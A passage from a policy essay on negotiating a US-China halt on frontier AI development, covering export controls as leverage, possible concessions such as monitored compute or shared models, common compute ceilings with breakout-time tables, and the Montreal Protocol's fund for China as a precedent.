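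| Before the talks | 55 | 40 | Refuses |
| When the treaty takes effect | 28 | 40 | Accepts |

The concession works only if China has to sign to get it. Goldstein and Salib (2026) also combine pressure with an offer in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They expect China to reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

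Critics reply that the controls make any American offer look like containment. Pressure works in a negotiation only if the other side believes that complying will end it. The Biden administration did not present its chip controls as a way to obtain a halt. Its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the aim was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. President Trump said in November 2026 that he wanted China to get only older chips and would not mind if it got none, according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026). Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wants the controls whether or not China agrees to a halt.

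If the United States broke the treaty and left China far behind, the outcome would be worth 10 to China. In the last row of the table, Beijing should then sign only if it thinks Washington is more than 60% likely to keep its word. The controls lower the value of racing, but they may also lower Beijing's estimate of that likelihood. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) gives a small example of the distrust. When its author reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

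Supporters can answer that the controls have already done their diplomatic damage, and that lifting them would not restore all the lost trust. That is probably right, but lifting them should still restore some, and new controls can add to the damage. So far the damage looks limited. *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that after the November rule on rented chips, China extended a pause on its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony while it waited to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Beijing can still retaliate, so it has leverage of its own. Chinese experts also seem open to persuasion. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found scepticism about a slowdown in China's technology and policy circles, much like the reaction in the United States, but not outright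 rejection.

The leverage from export controls may not last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use. With strict enforcement, the ratio in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. By 2030 it would reach 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only 5 to 1 if production grew well. A government that meant to trade the controls for a halt should therefore do so soon, while they still constrain China. Rhodium thinks the most likely course is a muddle between strict controls and deal-making, which might give Washington neither much leverage nor much trust.

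### Other things the United States could offer

To persuade the country that is behind to join a halt, an offer should narrow the gap without weakening the halt and be hard for the leader to withdraw, but few offers meet all three conditions.

| Offer | Does it narrow the gap? | Can the leader take it back? | Does it weaken the halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Yes | Only by refusing replacements | Yes, unless inspectors watch the chips |
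| Compute in monitored data centres | Yes, while access lasts | Easily if it hosts them, less easily elsewhere | Not much, if the chips can't train together |
| A common ceiling on chips | Yes | Yes, but it needs time to rebuild | No, if the ceiling is low |
| Equal votes | No | Only by leaving | No, though a veto can block inspections |
| Copies of models | Yes | No | Yes, if the models can do AI research |
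| Money | Hardly | Yes, by stopping payments | No |
| A place in a later joint project | Not during the halt | Yes | Only if the project starts too early |

MIRI would give members of its coalition access to shared computing power in monitored data centres for safe uses. Rhodium estimates that if Washington let Chinese firms rent compute from large American cloud companies, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would peak at 7 to 1 in 2027, then fall to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030, depending on Chinese chip production. But an American company could quickly cut off the service. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, and others wanted to keep China dependent on American compute, and Beijing wants to avoid that dependence.

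Moving the chips to China would solve that problem, but China could then seize them and start training. A third country would be a better host, if both governments trusted it. Inspectors could also make the chips less useful for breaching the agreement. Scher described dividing the chips into small groups and slowing the connections between groups. This would make a large training run very inefficient, because the groups have to exchange updates at every step. Running finished models requires hardly any communication between groups, so it could continue. Scher warned that better methods of training across distant chips might defeat this measure.

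**Equal votes.** The leader can easily offer a veto like the one China has in MIRI's draft agreement, because doing so doesn't require it to give up any hardware. The veto is useful mainly for stopping the leader from changing the terms later.

**Shared models or benefits.** *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could attract countries that are not at the frontier. It cites work by Claire Dennis and others, who think leading countries might also favor sharing if it enlarged their markets. Scher noted that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar offer by letting countries without nuclear weapons have nuclear power. MIRI's research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions benefit sharing as one way that rivals threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects might reach a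 verified agreement.

The leading country could compensate the other by giving it copies of its models, which, unlike other forms of compensation, could never be taken back. If each country had to share its models 12 months after training them, the country behind would always be a year behind during a race, but once a halt stopped new training, it would have every model within a year. The United States would object that its best models can find weaknesses in American software, and that a model able to do AI research would help China cheat on the halt. It could instead sell access to the models and keep the weights, but it could then withdraw that access later.

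**The trailing state could be offered a place in any later joint project.** Most proposed limits on AI development are meant to end at some point, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), because permanent ones would give up the benefits of further progress. A trailing state will want to know what happens to it when the limits end. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), and MIRI suggests that a single project under global monitoring might follow the halt it proposes.

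A guaranteed place in the project would ease China's fear that the leader will restart from a stronger position, but only if China believed the guarantee. Suppose the place is worth 70 to China if Washington honours the guarantee and 10 if it doesn't. If China could otherwise run an even race worth 55, it should accept only if it is at least 75% sure that Washington will honour the guarantee. The guarantee would be more believable if the project's chips were already in third countries when the halt began, though a site ready to train superintelligence would need to be very well guarded.

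### What a common ceiling would do

An agreement could set the same limit on chips for both countries, as Japan wanted for warships in 1934, instead of freezing the ratio between them. This idea seems to have no prominent advocate in the AI debate, but the numbers are more favourable than they first appear.

Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 2. A freeze keeps the ratio at 5 to 1. A common ceiling of 4 lets the follower double its compute but requires the leader to give up 6 units. If the banned system takes 60 unit-months to build, a leader with 10 units could build it in six months after breaking the agreement. This period is the leader's breakout time.

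| Rule | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Leader's breakout time | Follower's breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 10 | 2 | 6 months | 30 months |
| Common ceiling of 4 | 4 | 4 | 15 months | 15 months |
| Common ceiling of 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Leader cuts to 4, follower stays at 2 | 4 | 2 | 15 months | 30 months |

If other countries need nine months to discover a breach and respond, the freeze can't stop the leader, which could break out in six. A ceiling of 4 can stop both sides, because it raises the shortest breakout time from six months to 15. It also halves the follower's breakout time, which Washington would notice first. A ceiling of 10 would give China the same equality but make the halt worse, because both countries could break out in six months. So it matters a great deal whether an agreement closes the gap by reducing the leader's compute or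 by increasing the follower's.

The country that is behind should like a ceiling of 4 units if it can reach it. China might lack the memory and chipmaking machines to do so. The leader could then sell China 2 of the 6 units it holds above the ceiling and destroy the rest.

The leader is much harder to persuade. If the United States has about 30 million H100-equivalents and China has 4 million, a cap at twice China's stock would require the United States to give up 22 million, nearly three-quarters of its total. At the 2025 price MIRI quotes, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that hardware would cost almost $700 billion, though newer chips cost less for the same performance. An American government would accept this only if it was very afraid of superintelligence, and perhaps not even then if it thought it could trust itself with the extra chips.

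Equal stocks would not give equal breakout times if one country had better factories. Suppose that after the halt collapsed, the leader could add 5 units a year and the follower half a unit. Starting from 4 units each, the leader would finish in about 10 months and the follower in 14. The gap would be larger if the leader also had training methods that needed half the compute. MIRI's research agenda includes the question of how long countries with different starting points would need to make chips, build data centres or reach a given capability. Negotiators would need an answer before they could choose a ceiling.

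### The Montreal Protocol

Richer countries have paid China to accept a limit before. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and sprays. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of the CFCs, according to Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years.

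China and India refused to join on those terms. They used few CFCs at the time, but they had over a third of the world's population and their demand was rising fast. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double the 1986 level of CFC production even if all four kept to the rules. China and India therefore had a strong bargaining position, because they could have undone most of what the treaty achieved by staying out.

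*The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003) describes how China decided whether to join the Montreal Protocol. The State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. The Ministry of Chemical Industry worried about factories that had only just opened. The Ministry of Light Industry, which oversaw refrigerator makers, wanted to join because the treaty banned members from importing refrigerators containing CFCs from non-members. The ministries agreed that China would stay out until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid, and in 1989 China proposed an international fund.

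In London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol created a Multilateral Fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more as other countries joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The fund would pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of compliance, including converting factories, buying patents and retraining workers. Members also promised to transfer the best available substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions". Seven developing and seven developed countries would run the fund. If they could not reach consensus, a decision needed two-thirds of the votes and a majority of each group, so neither group could outvote the other.

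China deposited its accession on 14 June 1991, and the UN Environment Programme's director said the fund would have to rise to $200 million as a result (UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991)). The members agreed (Hansard, the British parliamentary record (1991)). China's accession released $40 million, half of the reserve, which was less than four cents for each of its 1.1 billion people. China could expect more later, and the Multilateral Fund adopted budgets of $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999. Zhao and Ortolano consider the money the main incentive, but access to export markets and technology must also have mattered.

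Once China had joined, some donors were slow to pay. By June 1991 the fund had received $12.7 million, less than a quarter of the pledges for that year. In December 1994 it was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Some experts told Zhao and Ortolano that rich countries had slowed their payments because they already had the signatures they wanted. China protected itself by saying in 1996 that it would meet the requirements if it received enough money and the necessary technology. Under a later arrangement, it received funds for a whole industry year by year, as long as it met that year's target.

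### Why a chemical is easier to give up

Refrigerator makers could give up CFCs because chemists could supply other coolants. China was much less willing to accept limits on a chemical it could not easily replace. By 2003 it had not ratified a 1992 amendment covering methyl bromide, a pesticide, largely because it lacked commercially viable replacements. There is no substitute for being the first to build superintelligence, and converting factories would not restore the military or economic power a state had given up.

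The payment also didn't make cheating easier, because a new refrigerant doesn't help anyone make CFCs. In an AI agreement, the compensation most likely to interest China is chips, chipmaking machines and strong models, and China would need the same things to break the halt. Money avoids this problem but hardly changes the balance of power. The sums would also have to be much larger. Scher contrasts a CFC market of around $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. One figure is the size of a market and the other is the value of a company, so they aren't directly comparable, but AI is clearly worth more.

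The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries would be the most dangerous part to copy. China's share of world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals reached 30% in 1997, partly because richer countries had stopped using them. The extra CFCs damaged the ozone layer gradually, and it could recover. If a similar exemption allowed one country to build an uncontrollable superintelligence, ending the exemption later would not undo the harm. Pfluger doubts that the protocol can serve as a model even for other environmental treaties, because few problems combine such clear and affordable payments with a credible threat of sanctions.

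Yearly compensation is more promising. In the example of the common ceiling, the leader could give up 2 units a year for three years while the follower gained two-thirds of a unit a year. The ratio between them would start at 5 to 1 and fall to 3 to 1 after the first year, 1.8 to 1 after the second, and 1 to 1 after the third. If the leader stopped after one year, as the follower might fear, the follower would still be better off than under a freeze, and it could stop cooperating too. The shortest breakout time would rise each year, from six months to seven and a half, then ten, then 15.
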